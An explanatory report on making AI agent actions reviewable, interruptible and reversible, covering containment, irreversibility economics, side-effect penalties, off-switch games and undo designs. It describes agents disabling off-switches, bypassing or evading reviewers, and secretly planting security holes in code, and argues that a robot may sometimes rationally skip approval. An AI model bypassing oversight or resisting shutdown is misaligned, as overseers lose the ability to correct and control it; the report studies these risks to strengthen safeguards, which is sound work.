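# Keeping AI decisions reviewable and reversible: what human review, undo and shutdown can do against catastrophic harm

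## What it means to review, stop or undo an AI decision

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools, such as by running code, sending messages, changing files or moving money. Each such action is a tool call. Companies give agents these powers so that people don't have to supervise every step, but this also means an agent's mistake can take effect before anyone sees it. The usual remedies are to have someone check an action before it happens, and to keep the ability to interrupt the agent while it works and to undo what it did.

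Office software, banks and factories have used such remedies for decades. People now also propose using them to keep AI systems from causing catastrophes. The most serious of these is a loss of control, in which people can no longer stop or correct an AI system, or can do so only by accepting extreme losses. How much the remedies can do depends heavily on the kind of action, and a small clerical job illustrates most of the distinctions.

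### One job, four actions

Suppose a mail-order company with 40,000 customers tells an agent to tidy its customer database. The agent can log in to the database and use the company's mailing service. It reads the records, corrects one, deletes a table that looks unused, and emails every customer to ask for an up-to-date address.

Reading seems the safest of these, but if the agent copies the names and addresses it has read into a message to an outside service, no backup can undo that. The company can decide beforehand which tables the login opens, and an employee can cut the connection halfway through. Reading itself changes nothing in the database, so there is nothing to put back afterwards.

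Suppose an AI agent correcting customer records finds two customers called J. Martin at one address and merges them, though they are father and daughter. A reviewer comparing the old and new records might catch the mistake, if they had some reason to doubt that the two were duplicates. Many databases can also hold a change as provisional until someone confirms it, which gives people time to stop the merge. After the merge, a clerk can split the record again if the database kept the old values. But if the daughter's invoice has already gone to her father, splitting the record won't reverse that.

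The table that looked unused is named "contacts_old", but it holds the list of people who asked the company to stop emailing them. Before the deletion, a reviewer could look up which programs still use the table, and would need to because the name is misleading. A database can drop a table of this size in a fraction of a second, so there is almost no time to stop the deletion once it starts. After that, recovery depends on the backup. If backups run once a night, the company loses whatever changed since the last one, and it loses the whole list if the agent's login could reach the backups too. Staff also need to be able to restore this table alone, because rolling the whole database back to its saved earlier state would erase the day's genuine orders.

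Then the email goes out to everybody, including the people on the deleted list. A glance at the text and the number of recipients would have been enough to raise a question beforehand. The sending can also be stopped partway through. If the mailing service sends 100 messages a second, the run takes just under seven minutes, and an employee who halts it after one minute spares 34,000 customers. The other 6,000 messages are already in mailboxes that the company does not own, so it can only apologise for them. Restoring the deleted table that evening brings back the list but does not recall any emails. A reviewer who judged each tool call alone could therefore have approved the deletion as recoverable and missed the harm that it set up.

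### What makes a decision reviewable

A decision is reviewable if someone can see it, has time to examine it, understands it and can change it. The mail-order company could fail on any of these. If the agent logs a deletion as "cleanup complete", nobody reading the log can tell that anything was deleted. If the agent proposes 40,000 corrections and a clerk spends five seconds on each, the review takes more than 55 hours, which is longer than the company will wait. A new employee might have time to examine a proposal to remove the table "contacts_old", but approve it without knowing what the table is. A customer-service worker might spot the bad email in the first minute but lack the authority to halt the mailing.

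In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, a review of what human supervision of AI can and cannot do, Manheim and Homewood (2025) treat the ability to detect failures as a prerequisite for everything else. They say another round of review helps when reviewers miss a mistake because they are fallible, but not when they lack the understanding needed to recognise it. For example, an AI model's changes to a complex program can go through automated tests, but Manheim and Homewood think real-time human oversight of the changes is not meaningful, because even the program's active developers very often do not understand what a change will do.

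The conditions can also stop being met even if nobody changes the AI system. A driverless car that pulls over after a fault and waits for instructions relies on somebody noticing that it has stopped. Manheim and Homewood point out that nobody might notice if the same car were carrying parcels instead of passengers.

### Restoring, compensating and neither

Undoing an action, in the strict sense, means restoration, which brings back the earlier state for other people as well as for the operator. For example, splitting the Martins' record before anything else has used it is restoration. Compensation is a later action that makes up for an effect without restoring the earlier state, such as a refund or the apology to the 6,000. An effect is irreversible when no available action restores the earlier state. Compensation may then be the only option left, and for some effects, such as a death, nothing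 anyone can offer adequately makes up for the loss.

These categories fit effects better than actions. A clerk could undo the merge's effect on the record, but nobody could undo its effect on the father, who has read the invoice. Researchers who build undo mechanisms for agents classify tools instead, so they have to decide which of a tool's effects count.

Reversibility usually has a deadline too. Banks stop some fraudulent payments as they happen and catch others soon enough to reverse them. Manheim and Homewood use this example to show that correcting an error afterwards is good enough only if somebody finds it and the cost of fixing it is acceptable. The same kind of payment may be impossible to reverse if the fraud surfaces a year later. Similarly, if the company keeps each backup for thirty days and discovers the missing list on the fortieth, the backups that contained the list are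 gone.

An operator who relies on data to reveal an AI system's errors may take a long time to notice some of them, because acting on an error can produce data that seems to confirm it. Manheim and Homewood cite predictive policing, where software forecasts where crime will occur. When police patrol a district more heavily because of a forecast, they record more crime there, which makes the forecast seem correct.

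### In the loop, on the loop, and the difference between oversight and control

People can step in before an action, during it or after it. With a human in the loop, the process waits for a person, as when the agent drafts the email and an employee must approve it. The point at which the action waits is called an approval gate. A program that decides whether to approve the action, usually an AI model itself, is called an automated reviewer. With a human on the loop, the agent acts without asking while a person watches and can intervene, like the employee who halts the mailing after a minute. Manheim and Homewood add a human "after the loop", like the manager at the mail-order company who reads the log the next morning.

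Putting a person in the loop can provide little real oversight, even though it sounds like the strongest form of control. Manheim and Homewood describe jobs in which a person just ticks a box to approve a decision that a computer has already made, in a system whose designers never meant it to respect that person's judgment. They think good designs exist, but designers have to argue for each one, and saying that a human is in the loop does not show that anyone is supervising the system. A person on the loop may be unable to keep up with the system. For example, nobody can supervise each injection of fuel in a car engine, so engineers set limits in advance.

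Laws and standards often use "oversight" and "control" of AI interchangeably. Manheim and Homewood distinguish the two and use "supervision" to cover both. In their usage, control consists of operational measures taken before or during a system's operation to prevent failures. It includes programmed limits, isolated test environments, shutdown procedures and the human in the loop. Oversight either reviews what has already happened or works at the level of management and policy. It includes audits, accident reports, liability, the right to appeal an automated judgment to a person, and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system before release to find its weaknesses.

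The distinction between control and oversight is not always sharp. An inspector at the end of an automated production line is part of the control system if that system is taken to be the whole factory, but oversees it if the system is only the machines. A human on the loop does both, overseeing the agent and triggering a control when something looks wrong.

Even so, the distinction helps expose a common evasion. A company that reads its agent's logs every Friday can truthfully say it has oversight, but that review would not have stopped the email on Tuesday. Oversight can prevent a failure only when it leads to some control. For example, an alarm that goes off when an agent starts deleting tables is useful if a person or program can then halt the agent.

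Control also has a weakness, because it needs either limits that someone wrote beforehand or a person who can judge on the spot. A rule like "Never delete a table" is easy to write and easy for a program to enforce. But the rule the company really wanted was "Never merge two customers who are different people", which no one can enforce without knowing who the customers are. The more varied an agent's work, the more of its rules depend on this kind of knowledge.

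### Three uses of the word "containment"

Review, interruption and undo are often grouped under "containment", a word with several meanings. In the oldest discussions of advanced AI, it means isolation, or "boxing", in which the developer runs the system on a computer cut off from the world except for a few narrow channels in and out. Boxing does little to limit the usefulness of a system that only answers questions, but it makes a system meant to act nearly useless, since a perfectly boxed agent cannot do things like send an email.

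At the other extreme, "containment" refers to whole technologies. Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023) says the word was once the standard term for American policy towards the Soviet Union and is now used mostly about nuclear power. In a Marketplace interview, *It's imperative and nearly impossible to contain artificial intelligence, expert says* (2023), Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind who now runs Microsoft's AI division, defined containment as always being able to slow down, or even completely stop, any technology at any point in its development or deployment. This would depend on laws, treaties, licences and customs as much as on engineering. P2P Foundation's *Technological Containtment*, a wiki entry that quotes a very similar definition, lists the printing press and the crossbow among the things people have tried to contain.

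From here on, "containment" means limiting what an AI system can do and how far its effects can spread, whatever its aims. This covers more than isolating one machine but less than governing an entire technology. The mail-order company contains its agent when it gives the agent a login that cannot delete tables, caps the mailing tool at fifty messages a day and stores the backups where the agent cannot reach them. Approval gates and rollback are also forms of containment, since gates restrict which actions go through and rollback restricts how long their effects last.

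Alignment differs from containment in that it means making an AI system's aims and conduct match what its designers or users intend. An aligned and competent agent, even with a login that could delete anything, would have checked what "contacts_old" was for. Containment limits the harm an agent can do when it does not check. A login without deletion rights blocks the deletion whether the cause is carelessness, a misread instruction or something worse.

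The research field called AI control, which differs from control in Manheim and Homewood's sense, focuses on measures meant to keep an AI system safe even if it works against its overseers. A researcher in this field would assume that the agent may be trying to smuggle out the customer list, and would ask whether the restricted login and the reviewers could stop it. Manheim and Homewood count part of this work as control, a category that also covers much simpler machines and more ordinary failures, but they class its red-teaming as oversight. The same restricted login can therefore count as containment, as control in their sense, and as part of AI control. Even if it stops mistakes, it may not stop a capable system that resists it.

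### Which should come first

Suleyman has taken a firm position on the order of containment and alignment, though he did not start with one. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, an essay on the kind of advanced AI that Microsoft means to build, Suleyman (2025) defined "contain" as "secure and control" and "align" as making a system "care" enough about humans not to harm them. He wrote that people would have to contain and align a superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human performance at all tasks, constantly and "in perpetuity", because it would keep improving itself. He added that nobody he had met had a reassuring account of how to do this. He proposed building systems for particular fields, such as medicine, with real restrictions on their autonomy.

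In January 2026, he ranked containment ahead of alignment in a post on the social network X. "You can't steer something you can't control," he wrote, as quoted in the news report *Microsoft AI CEO*. "Containment has to come first—or alignment is the equivalent of asking nicely." By then he was clearly using "containment" to mean limits on what an AI system can do, and no longer only society's control over a technology.

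He puts containment first but still considers alignment necessary. He told Bloomberg that both were "necessary prerequisites" for releasing superintelligent tools, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief*. His latest statement is blunter. The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026) quoted him on 1 December as saying "if we can't align it we should not build it". The same article paraphrases him as wanting companies to stop developing models that they cannot reliably control, which blurs the distinction he had drawn between alignment and containment at the start of the year.

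The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* divides the ways of making a very capable AI safe into capability control, which limits what the system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals. Boxing and off-switches belong to capability control, as does most of what this report calls containment. Bostrom recommends these methods only as a supplement to alignment. He reasons that a more intelligent system is better at finding flaws in its restraints, so the restraints weaken as the danger grows, and safety eventually has to come from the system's goals.

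Suleyman and Bostrom are partly answering different questions. Suleyman asks what a developer must have in place before trying to steer a system at all, while Bostrom asks what still protects people once the system is more capable than they are. A developer could accept both views and build the limits first without expecting them to last. The views conflict when developers can contain a system today but don't know how to align it, and take the containment as a reason to keep making it more capable.

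## Theory: why irreversible actions call for more caution, and whether machines can be built to show it

### The value of waiting

Someone who can reverse a decision can reasonably make it on weak evidence, because they can change it if better evidence arrives. If they can't reverse it, the better evidence comes too late. Economists worked this out in the 1970s while studying land use. A planner who leaves a valley wild this year can still flood it for a reservoir next year, but can't restore the wild valley after flooding it.

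Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that a planner who expects to learn more about what wilderness is worth should be slower to develop it than one who ignores that prospect. The economist Claude Henry made a similar argument the same year and called it the irreversibility effect. Both results hold even for a planner who has no dislike of risk and cares only about the average outcome.

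Suppose an action earns 10 immediately. Later, it has a 90% chance of earning another 20 and a 10% chance of losing 200. We will soon find out which will happen.

- Acting now is worth 10 + 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 200 = 8.
- Never acting is worth 0.
- Waiting for the answer, then acting only if it is good, is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18.

A planner who compared only "now" with "never" would go ahead, since 8 is more than 0. Waiting is better than both, because it gives up the immediate 10 but removes a one-in-ten chance of losing 200. Economists call the value of being able to learn before committing quasi-option value. Here it is the whole 18, because a planner who waited and learned nothing would turn down a gamble worth −2 and end up with 0.

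The later gain of 20 counts equally towards acting now and waiting, so it doesn't affect the choice. Waiting is better if the chance of harm times the size of the loss (20 here) exceeds the immediate benefit (10). With a loss of 200, waiting is better once the chance of harm passes 5%.

Now suppose the planner can undo the act for 5 when bad news arrives, before the loss of 200 happens. Acting now is then worth 10 + 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 5 = 27.5, while waiting is still worth 18, so acting becomes the better choice even though the odds have not changed. This is the basic case for treating an AI agent's actions differently according to whether anyone can undo them. The mail-order company can sensibly let its agent correct an address without asking but make it wait before deleting a table.

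Waiting helps only if the planner learns something in the meantime. If the planner's enquiries reveal only half of the harmful cases, waiting has an expected value of 0.9 × 20 − 0.05 × 200 = 8, the same as acting at once. Likewise, a rule that pauses an agent for an hour achieves nothing if nobody checks anything during that time.

Delay can be irreversible too. A patient can die while the hospital waits for a second opinion. Pollution poses the same problem on a larger scale, since cutting emissions commits firms to equipment they can't resell, while not cutting leaves gases in the air for a very long time. Economists who modelled both commitments together found no simple rule in favour of waiting, and in at least one model, high enough uncertainty about the damage was a reason to cut emissions immediately.

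But waiting is also a choice, and its risks belong in the same calculation. If the opportunity in the example might disappear during the wait, waiting is still better unless the chance of that is above five in nine. At five in nine, the expected value of waiting is 18 × 4/9 = 8, the same as acting now. If waiting instead carried a one-in-ten risk of losing 200, it would be worth 18 − 20 = −2, and the planner should act now. By this argument, the planner should make whichever choice keeps the more valuable options open. That is often the slower choice, but a designer who makes an agent stop whenever it is unsure has to check that stopping is safe.

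### When a review is worth its cost

Reviewing an action before taking it provides information, but the review can cost more than that information is worth. Let p be the chance that a proposed action is harmful, L the loss if a harmful action goes through, and B the benefit of a good action. A reviewer costs c per action, catches a share d of the harmful actions, and wrongly blocks a share f of the good ones.

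If every action goes through without review, the average result is (1−p)·B − p·L. With review, it is (1−p)·(1−f)·B − p·(1−d)·L − c. Subtracting one from the other shows that review pays when

p·d·L > c + (1−p)·f·B

The left side is the harm the reviewer prevents on average. The right side is the reviewer's time and the good work lost to false alarms.

In an invented example for the mail-order company, 2% of the agent's proposed deletions are harmful, and each harmful one costs $5,000. A clerk catches 60% of the harmful deletions, spends $4 worth of time on each request, and wrongly blocks 5% of the good deletions, which are worth $10 each. On average, review then prevents $60 of harm per request and costs $4.49. If the agent is fixing spelling instead, and a bad fix costs $2, the same clerk prevents about two cents of harm per request for at least $4.

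The loss L is the harm that remains after people have repaired what they can. If a backup reduces the cost of a bad deletion from $5,000 to $50, the clerk prevents only 60 cents of harm per request and is no longer worth the $4.49. An operator whose staff can review only a few requests a day should therefore have them review actions that nobody can undo. The operator also then depends on the backup, because the loss returns to $5,000 if the backup doesn't work.

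The detection rate d is the least reliable number in the formula, and researchers have had to measure it by experiment. It is unlikely to stay fixed, because a reviewer who sees hundreds of harmless requests may stop reading them properly. It also depends on whether the harm is accidental or deliberate. A careless agent's mistakes are more or less random, but an agent working against its overseers would pick the harmful actions that reviewers are worst at spotting. A detection rate measured on honest mistakes would be far too optimistic for the second kind of agent.

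Review can also be worth its cost under the formula and still leave a high risk of disaster. Suppose an action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $10 billion disaster, and reviewers catch half of the disasters. Review prevents $5,000 of harm per action on average, which justifies almost any reviewer's salary. Over a million such actions, though, the expected number of disasters falls only from one to one half. If that is still unacceptable, the options are to find better reviewers or to stop the agent from taking the action at all.

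### Teaching an agent to keep its options open

Because review takes so many resources, researchers have tried to build caution into the agent itself. Most of the foundational work dates from 2017 to 2019 and concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The designer writes a formula for the reward but may leave out things that matter. If a robot earns points for crossing a room quickly and the formula has no penalty for breaking a vase, the robot will knock the vase over when that is faster than going around it.

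It would take forever to list every object that the robot should leave alone. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, instead subtracted a general penalty for disruption:

total reward = task reward − β · d(current state; baseline state)

The baseline is a comparison state, such as the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing. The function d measures how far the current state is from the baseline, and β sets how heavily that distance is penalized. Because this is a penalty and not a ban, an agent asked to make an omelette can still break eggs if the reward for the omelette is large enough.

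Their measure, relative reachability, looks at how many situations the agent can still get to. Write R(x; y) for how easily it can get from state x to state y. R is 1 if the agent is already there, shrinks with each step needed, and is 0 if there is no way to get there. For a current state s, a baseline b and a set S of all possible states, the penalty is

d(s; b) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0), summed over every state x in S

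This is the average loss of reachability. States that have become easier to reach don't count.

One of their tests used a gridworld, a small simulated world of squares, where a box stands between the agent and its goal. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point per move. The shortest route requires pushing the box down into a corner, where it stays permanently. A slightly longer route requires pushing it to the right, and the agent can still move it back from there. As an invented example, suppose there are 100 possible states, and pushing the box right makes 10 of them unreachable while pushing it into the corner makes 60 unreachable. The penalties are then 0.1 and 0.6. With β at 10 and the penalty applied once, the agent loses 5 more points for pushing the box into the corner than for pushing it right, so the longer route scores higher even if it takes two extra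 moves.

In Krakovna and colleagues' test, the agent without a penalty took the shortcut, and the agents with a relative reachability penalty took the longer route. An older penalty, which measured only whether the agent could return to the baseline state, failed because it was at its maximum for both routes. Neither route allowed an exact return, since even after pushing the box right and back again, the agent ends up on the wrong side of it. The older penalty is also no larger for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one.

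Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced reachable states with achievable goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of extra reward functions alongside its real task. Before each action, the agent compares how well it could pursue each extra goal after acting with how well it could pursue it after doing nothing:

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

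AUP reward(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could collect on extra goal i by taking action a and then pursuing that goal as well as possible, with later rewards counting for less. The symbol ∅ means doing nothing, R is the reward for the real task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The scale is usually the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), so that the size of the penalty doesn't depend on the units.

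Surprisingly, the extra goals can be random. Turner and colleagues normally used 30, but five were enough to make the agent careful not to wedge a crate in a corner. Their explanation is that a wedged crate gets in the way of very many goals, probably including the one the designer should have written down.

They compared several agents on five small gridworlds:

| Test | What the agent should not do | No penalty | Relative reachability | Full AUP |
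|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Wedge a crate in a corner | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Damage | Bump into a person walking about | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Correction | Disable its off-switch | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Offset | Rescue a vase, then put it back to be destroyed | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Interference | Stop a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The failures come mostly from the choice of baseline. If the baseline is the world as it was at the start, the agent has a reason to prevent all change, including changes other people make. In a test by Krakovna and colleagues, a hungry customer at a conveyor-belt restaurant was about to eat a dish of sushi, and agents with this baseline took the sushi off the belt. If the baseline is the world in which the agent never acted, an intact vase in the Offset test counts as a deviation, because the vase would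 have been smashed without the agent. The agent therefore collects its reward for rescuing the vase and then puts it back on the belt.

A stepwise baseline instead compares the result of the agent's latest action with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only that action. This fixed both problems in the gridworlds, but it relies on "doing nothing" being harmless. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash. The agent is not penalized for spilling coffee, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

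The relative reachability agent disabled its off-switch for another reason. Its penalty counted only lost options, and an agent that avoids shutdown has more options than one that accepts it. AUP penalizes gains as well as losses, so avoiding shutdown incurs a large penalty, but only if the agent looks several steps ahead. In an example from Turner and colleagues, the agent has two moves in which to disable the switch. If it does nothing on the first move, it can still disable the switch on the second, so disabling it immediately makes little difference by comparison. With their usual settings, the penalty for disabling the switch is 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give 250. The version of AUP that could not simulate future steps failed the test for this reason.

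Other researchers have tried to have agents learn from experience which actions they can undo. Eysenbach and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, trained an agent both to do a task and to get back to the starting situation. The agent doesn't take an action if its estimated chance of getting back is too low. Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, trained a program to guess which of two observations came first. The order is obvious in film of a glass breaking but not in film of a pendulum, so an action that leads to an obvious "after" is probably irreversible. This reversibility-aware reinforcement learning needs no list of states, but it can judge an action irreversible just because the agent has never reversed it. An agent that has only ever walked from left to right produces much the same records as one that can't walk back.

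All of these methods have trouble with harmful actions that are easy to reverse. If a payroll agent withholds everyone's wages for a month and then pays them, some staff may have missed their rent, but the accounts end up in order, so a penalty on permanent changes in them would be close to zero. A penalty would also miss a leak of the customer list, unless the agent's model of the world included what outsiders know.

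Scale is the other big problem. Relative reachability compares every state with every other, and Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged that they could not compute it exactly for anything more complex than a gridworld. A database with 40,000 customers and one yes-or-no entry for each has 2^40,000 possible states, a number with more than 12,000 digits. AUP avoids comparing all these states but still has to estimate how well the agent could do on each extra goal, which is a hard learning problem once the agent is working on the open internet.

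Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, have adapted AUP to agents built on language models. They replace the extra goals with scores from a panel of weaker AI models, and penalise an action by how much its scores differ from those of a cautious fallback action. They also adjust λ as the agent works:

new λ = λ + η · (loss − α)

The loss is 1 if the last action did harm and 0 if it didn't, α is the rate of harm the operator will accept, and η sets the speed of adjustment. If the fallback action is always harmless and the operator sees each loss, the long-run rate of harm is provably at most α, even if an adversary chooses the situations.

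They tested this on 300 programming tasks. For each task, an agent wrote a minimal patch, a medium one and a thorough one, and half the time it had secret instructions to plant a security hole in the thorough patch. With no oversight, 55% of the chosen patches contained a planted hole and 29% solved the task. With a target of 5%, 5.0% contained a hole, but only 14.3% solved the task. Always choosing the minimal patch would have solved 12%, so the method lost most of the benefit of the better patches. It reduced performance less in a text-based game where players can lie and steal, cutting violations from 21.5% of steps to 10.9%, against a target of 10%, while the score fell from 54 to 49.

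Overman and Bayati say the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes, and the update rule shows why. In the programming test η was 0.3, so with a 5% target one harmful patch raised λ by 0.285 and each harmless patch lowered it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless patches in a row therefore removed the extra caution. Because the system becomes more careful in response to losses, it can work for security holes that someone can patch, but it is useless against a loss that can only happen once.

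*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) cites reset policies and relative reachability as precedents for a more modest approach, a written register that rates ordinary software tools by how fully people can undo a mistake.

### Agents that do not learn to avoid interruption

Penalties are meant to make an agent careful before it acts. The second remedy is interruption, but a learning agent that loses reward each time someone stops it can learn to avoid the people who stop it.

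*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors or 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, which its owners care about more. But it rains half the time, and when it rains someone has to switch the robot off and bring it in, so it gets no reward. This lowers the average reward for carrying to 0.5. The robot treats the interruptions as part of the task, so it learns to stay indoors, which its owners didn't intend.

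Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary takeover of an agent's behaviour, and want the agent to learn as though it will never be interrupted again. They call an agent safely interruptible if it eventually chooses the actions that would be best without interruptions, even after many interruptions during training.

Some standard methods already have this property. In Q-learning, the agent updates its estimate for an action using the best action available next, whatever it actually does next, so a forced stop doesn't lower the estimate. In a similar method called Sarsa, the agent uses the action it actually took, so forced stops do affect what it learns. Orseau and Armstrong showed that a small change to Sarsa fixes this. They also proved that even an idealised agent, too powerful for any real computer to run, could be safely interruptible in a broad class of predictable worlds.

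The proof for Q-learning requires the agent to keep exploring, so early in training the stop button must sometimes fail. Under one schedule in the paper, at its simplest setting, the agent obeys with probability 1 − 1/√n in a situation it has met n times. It therefore ignores one press in ten after 100 visits and one in a hundred after 10,000. Designers can choose a constant that makes the agent obey more often, but the probability reaches 1 only in the limit of infinitely many visits. The proof also assumes that the agent can get from every state to every other state, which rules out irreversible actions, and it assumes that the designers wrote the correct reward. Safe interruptibility solves a problem in training, but it doesn't give an agent a reason to keep its stop button working.

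### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for such a reason in *The Off-Switch Game*. In their game, a robot is considering an action but doesn't know its value to a human, U. The robot can act at once without asking the human, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot aims only to get the best result for the human.

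If the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, because the human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. This is the same argument as the one for quasi-option value, with the human's decision as the new information.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Deferring to a perfect overseer is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because the overseer stops every bad action. Now suppose the overseer is wrong 40% of the time, blocking 40% of good actions and allowing 40% of bad ones. Deferring is then worth 0.8 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.4 × 20 = 3.2, which is less than 4, so a robot acting purely in the human's interest would ignore this overseer. Deferring is better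 than acting at once only if the overseer's error rate is below one in three.

The condition for when review is worthwhile gives the same answer. With p = 0.2, d = 0.6, L = 20, f = 0.4, B = 10 and no cost for the reviewer's time, review prevents 2.4 of harm and blocks 3.2 of good work. The net loss of 0.8 equals the gap between 4 and 3.2. So a loyal robot has reason to bypass a reviewer the company would be better off without.

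Most of the damage in this example comes from false alarms. A lenient reviewer who catches only 20% of the bad actions but wrongly blocks just 5% of the good ones brings the value to 4.4, which is better than acting alone and much better than consulting the reviewer with the 40% error rate. An unreliable reviewer is useful when the loss from a bad action falls in a middle range. If that loss is 30 instead of 20, even the reviewer with the 40% error rate is worth consulting, at 2.4 against 2 for acting alone. If it is more than 60, that reviewer lets through so much harm that the robot should drop the action altogether.

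Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assumed that people mostly make mistakes when little is at stake. With a moderate amount of this error, a human would approve the good action in the example 73% of the time and the bad one only 12% of the time. Deferring would then be worth about 5.4. This assumption seems too generous for reviewers of AI agents, who may not see that the stakes are high, as with the table "contacts_old".

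Their example of a bad overseer is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler can't judge its driving, so an off-switch within reach would make the journey more dangerous. In general, the less uncertain a robot is about what it should do, the better the human's judgement has to be before the robot should defer. A completely certain robot has a reason to defer only to a human who never errs.

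A machine can also be too uncertain, in which case it asks people about everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that more doubt than the evidence supports reduces the value of a robot's work, and that the loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same balance between a robot too sure to be corrected and one too unsure to be useful. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon changed the game so that the machine learns a person's preferences from their choices, and the person chooses more or less at random between options that are nearly equally good. The machine still left its off-switch alone only if it was uncertain about what the person wanted.

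A reviewer can also be a poor judge simply because the machine knows something that they don't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show this with a user who wants to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether its deletion code is of the old or the new type. All four combinations are equally likely:

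| Operating system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing gets deleted) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a perfectly rational user says yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0, for an average of 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, for an average of 1.75. So an assistant should sometimes skip the approval even if it wants exactly what the user wants and the user always makes the best decision given what they know. If the assistant could tell the user which type of code it had, the user could decide every case correctly and the average would be 2. An approval request that leaves out the important fact can be worse than no request. However, Garber and colleagues found cases in which giving the human more information, or allowing limited communication,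 made it best for the assistant to defer less often.

The sums in these games use the machine's own estimates, which may be wrong. Suppose the robot believes its action has a 0.8 probability of being good, but the true probability is 0.5. It bypasses the overseer who errs 40% of the time because it expects a payoff of 4, but the true average is −5. Deferring would have averaged −1. Even this unreliable overseer would have reduced the average loss because the robot was overconfident, but an overconfident robot is also the least likely to consult an overseer. Operators therefore have good reason not to let an agent decide for itself when a reviewer is too unreliable to consult.

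The games also assume that the machine and the human want the same thing. Suppose instead that an agent gains 10 whenever its action goes through, whether or not the action harms anyone. Acting at once gives it 10. Submitting to a perfect overseer, who approves 80% of its actions, gives it 8 on average, and submitting to the overseer who errs 40% of the time, and so approves 56%, gives it 5.6. The agent does best by bypassing any reviewer who ever says no. Better reviewers can catch more of what it submits, but this doesn't give it a reason to submit anything. To make it submit its actions, the operator needs limits that it cannot get around, such as a login without permission to delete.

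## Tests of undo mechanisms for AI agents

The calculations above used a known cost for undoing an action, such as $50 to repair a bad deletion from a backup. That cost applies only if someone has built an undo mechanism and it works when the operator needs it. Since 2024, several research groups have designed undo mechanisms for AI agents, and a few have tested whether the mechanisms restore the earlier state.

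### Making an action recoverable

Suppose the mail-order company's agent is about to change the price list. The company can take the change back if five things happen:

1. Before the change, a program saves everything the undo will need in a place the agent cannot overwrite.
2. The agent makes the change.
3. Somebody notices that the change was wrong while the saved copy still exists.
4. The company restores the old prices and compensates for any effects it can't reverse, for example by refunding customers who paid too much.
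5. The undo leaves alone any prices that other employees have changed in the meantime.

An undo system has to save data before the agent acts, because the action may destroy the information needed to reverse it. *CoAgent* (2026), a design for several agents working on the same system, gives the example of a command that deletes an entire database. Each CoAgent tool therefore has three parts. The first copies whatever a reversal would need just before the action, the second performs the action, and the third is a script that can restore the earlier state. The system deletes the copy once the agent's session commits and its changes become final, so people have to notice a mistake before then. No script can reverse an external email or a payment, so CoAgent labels those tools unrecoverable and makes an agent wait to use them until the agents ahead of it have finished.

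### Transactions and sagas

Most of these ideas come from databases. A transaction is a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all. For example, a bank transfer subtracts $100 from one account and adds it to another. If the computer fails between the two steps, the database rolls back the first. Until the program commits the transaction, it can still undo the changes, and other users normally don't see them.

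This works well for changes that take a fraction of a second in one database, but a job that takes hours may make other users wait for the records, and an airline and a hotel don't share a database. In 1987, the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga for long jobs. A saga is a series of small transactions that each take effect immediately and each come with a compensating transaction. If a step fails, the system runs the compensations for the completed steps in reverse order.

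*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applied sagas to teams of AI agents. Its example is a trip with five bookings: a flight from San Francisco to Berlin, a Berlin hotel, a train to Cologne, a Cologne hotel and a flight home. If the Cologne hotel is full, the system cancels the train, then the Berlin hotel, then the flight to Berlin. A saga often compensates for completed steps without fully restoring the earlier state. Here, the traveller again has no bookings but may have paid cancellation fees, and the Berlin hotel may have turned away another guest in the meantime.

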